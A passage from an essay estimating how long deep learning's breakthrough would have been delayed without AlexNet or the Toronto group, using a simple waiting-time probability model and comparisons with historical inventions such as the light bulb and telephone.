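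| Requirement | Vacuum tubes and the computer | Faster computers since 1989 and AlexNet | Graphics cards and AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | Yes | Yes, for image search and reading documents | Yes |
| Earlier attempts without it | Several working machines | LeCun's digit reader and its successors | Google's cluster of ordinary processors |
| Measurable improvement | About 2,000-fold | Several million-fold | About 5 to 15-fold |
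| Did it make the difference? | Yes | Largely | Partly, since more money or time could replace it |

Crawford's test therefore supports the claim that AlexNet wasn't possible until computers got faster, but it gives much less support to the claim that graphics cards were necessary.

Claims that an invention could have come much earlier also need testing, and The Roots of Progress requires checking every part, material and manufacturing process. Crawford once described an early form of bicycle as made only of wood and iron, but a reader told him that it reportedly used brass ball bearings, a much newer technology. Someone who argues that a rich laboratory could have built AlexNet in 2005 has to check its small parts in the same way, including dropout and the simpler units. The units had old precedents, but dropout is harder to dismiss as an obstacle because it was still new in 2012.

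Crawford (2022) adds that a wait is interesting only if it is unusually long. Because an invention also needs a market and ideas take time to spread, he is not surprised by a gap of a decade or more between a key technology and a commercial product. AlexNet's three-year wait was very short by that standard.

### From a wait to a delay

The length of the wait before a discovery gives a rough estimate of the delay without the discoverer. Suppose that once the ingredients exist, the chance of success is the same every year. The first discoverer succeeds after a wait of *W*₁. Without that person, the next would have succeeded after a further wait of *W*₂. If the discoverer was only a small part of a large field, both waits depend on the same yearly chance, so each is equally likely to be the longer one. More generally, the probability that the second wait is more than *c* times as long as the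 first is

*P*(*W*₂ > *c* × *W*₁) = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

For AlexNet, with a first wait of about three years, this gives:

| Delay | Chance that the real delay is longer |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% |
| 3 years | 50% |
| 9 years | 25% |
| 27 years | 10% |

The median delay is three years, with a 50% chance that the delay is between one and nine years. The range is wide because a single wait is little evidence. Much longer delays are also possible, since the formula allows that AlexNet may have come early by luck.

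Two of the assumptions are clearly wrong for AlexNet, and correcting them moves the estimate in opposite directions. The chance of success was rising every year because graphics cards were getting faster and the speech results had made companies interested, which makes the estimated delay shorter. But the Toronto group was a large part of a small field, so removing it would have reduced the field's combined chance and made the delay longer. If the group accounted for half of the yearly chance, the median delay doubles to six years.

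The likely delay from losing the Toronto group depends on how many other groups were close. If each serious group has a 10% chance a year of succeeding, the median delay is 6.6 years with one group, 2.2 years with three and 1.1 years with six. In 2012, the New York teams, Google and Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, at least, had most of what they needed. An estimate of one to two years requires a combined chance of about 30 to 50% a year, which is more than ten times the usual rate at which scientists beat each other to a result. That is still believable, because many people already thought recognising photographs was an important goal. The chance might have been even higher if most researchers had thought neural networks were the way to reach it, but they did not.

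### The closest comparison for deep learning

The light bulb is the best match for AlexNet. Many people had built bulbs and neural networks before better tools made them practical. Swan was in a similar position to Schmidhuber's group, whose DanNet worked well but lacked the features needed for large photographs. Edison combined a known principle with a design that could light a district, much as Krizhevsky and Sutskever did with a design that could handle a million photographs. The comparison suggests that a good network for some kind of picture would have been delayed by less than a year, and a result on the scale of AlexNet by one to three years.

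The telephone is a slightly worse match, because Bell and Gray filed on the same day for nearly the same thing, whereas no second team was about to enter the ImageNet contest with a deep network. But Gray had almost the whole invention and still did not pursue its most important use. The Lugano group could have done the same with DanNet, so DanNet's existence does not guarantee that the delay would have been short.

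The history of natural selection is a closer parallel to the field's switch to deep learning than to the first strong result. Without Darwin, Wallace's essay would still have put the theory into print on time, but it would not have supplied Darwin's evidence. A strong result from Lugano might likewise have left most computer vision researchers unconvinced. But the decades of resistance that some theories met are a poor guide here. Computer vision researchers could test a new method much faster than biologists could test natural selection, because they had a shared contest and could download working code. Once someone had produced a clear win on large photographs, the switch would probably have followed within one to three years.

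These comparisons do not fit the case in which everyone around Hinton since 1990 is removed. Davy's suggestion about anaesthesia and Mendel's paper are closer, because in both a workable idea lacked people to pursue it. Both ideas were neglected for more than thirty years, but neither had anything like the falling price of computing, which made neural networks easier to try every year. The two cases are a reason to take seriously the upper end of the estimated three-to-eight-year delay from losing the whole circle, and to allow some chance of a longer one.
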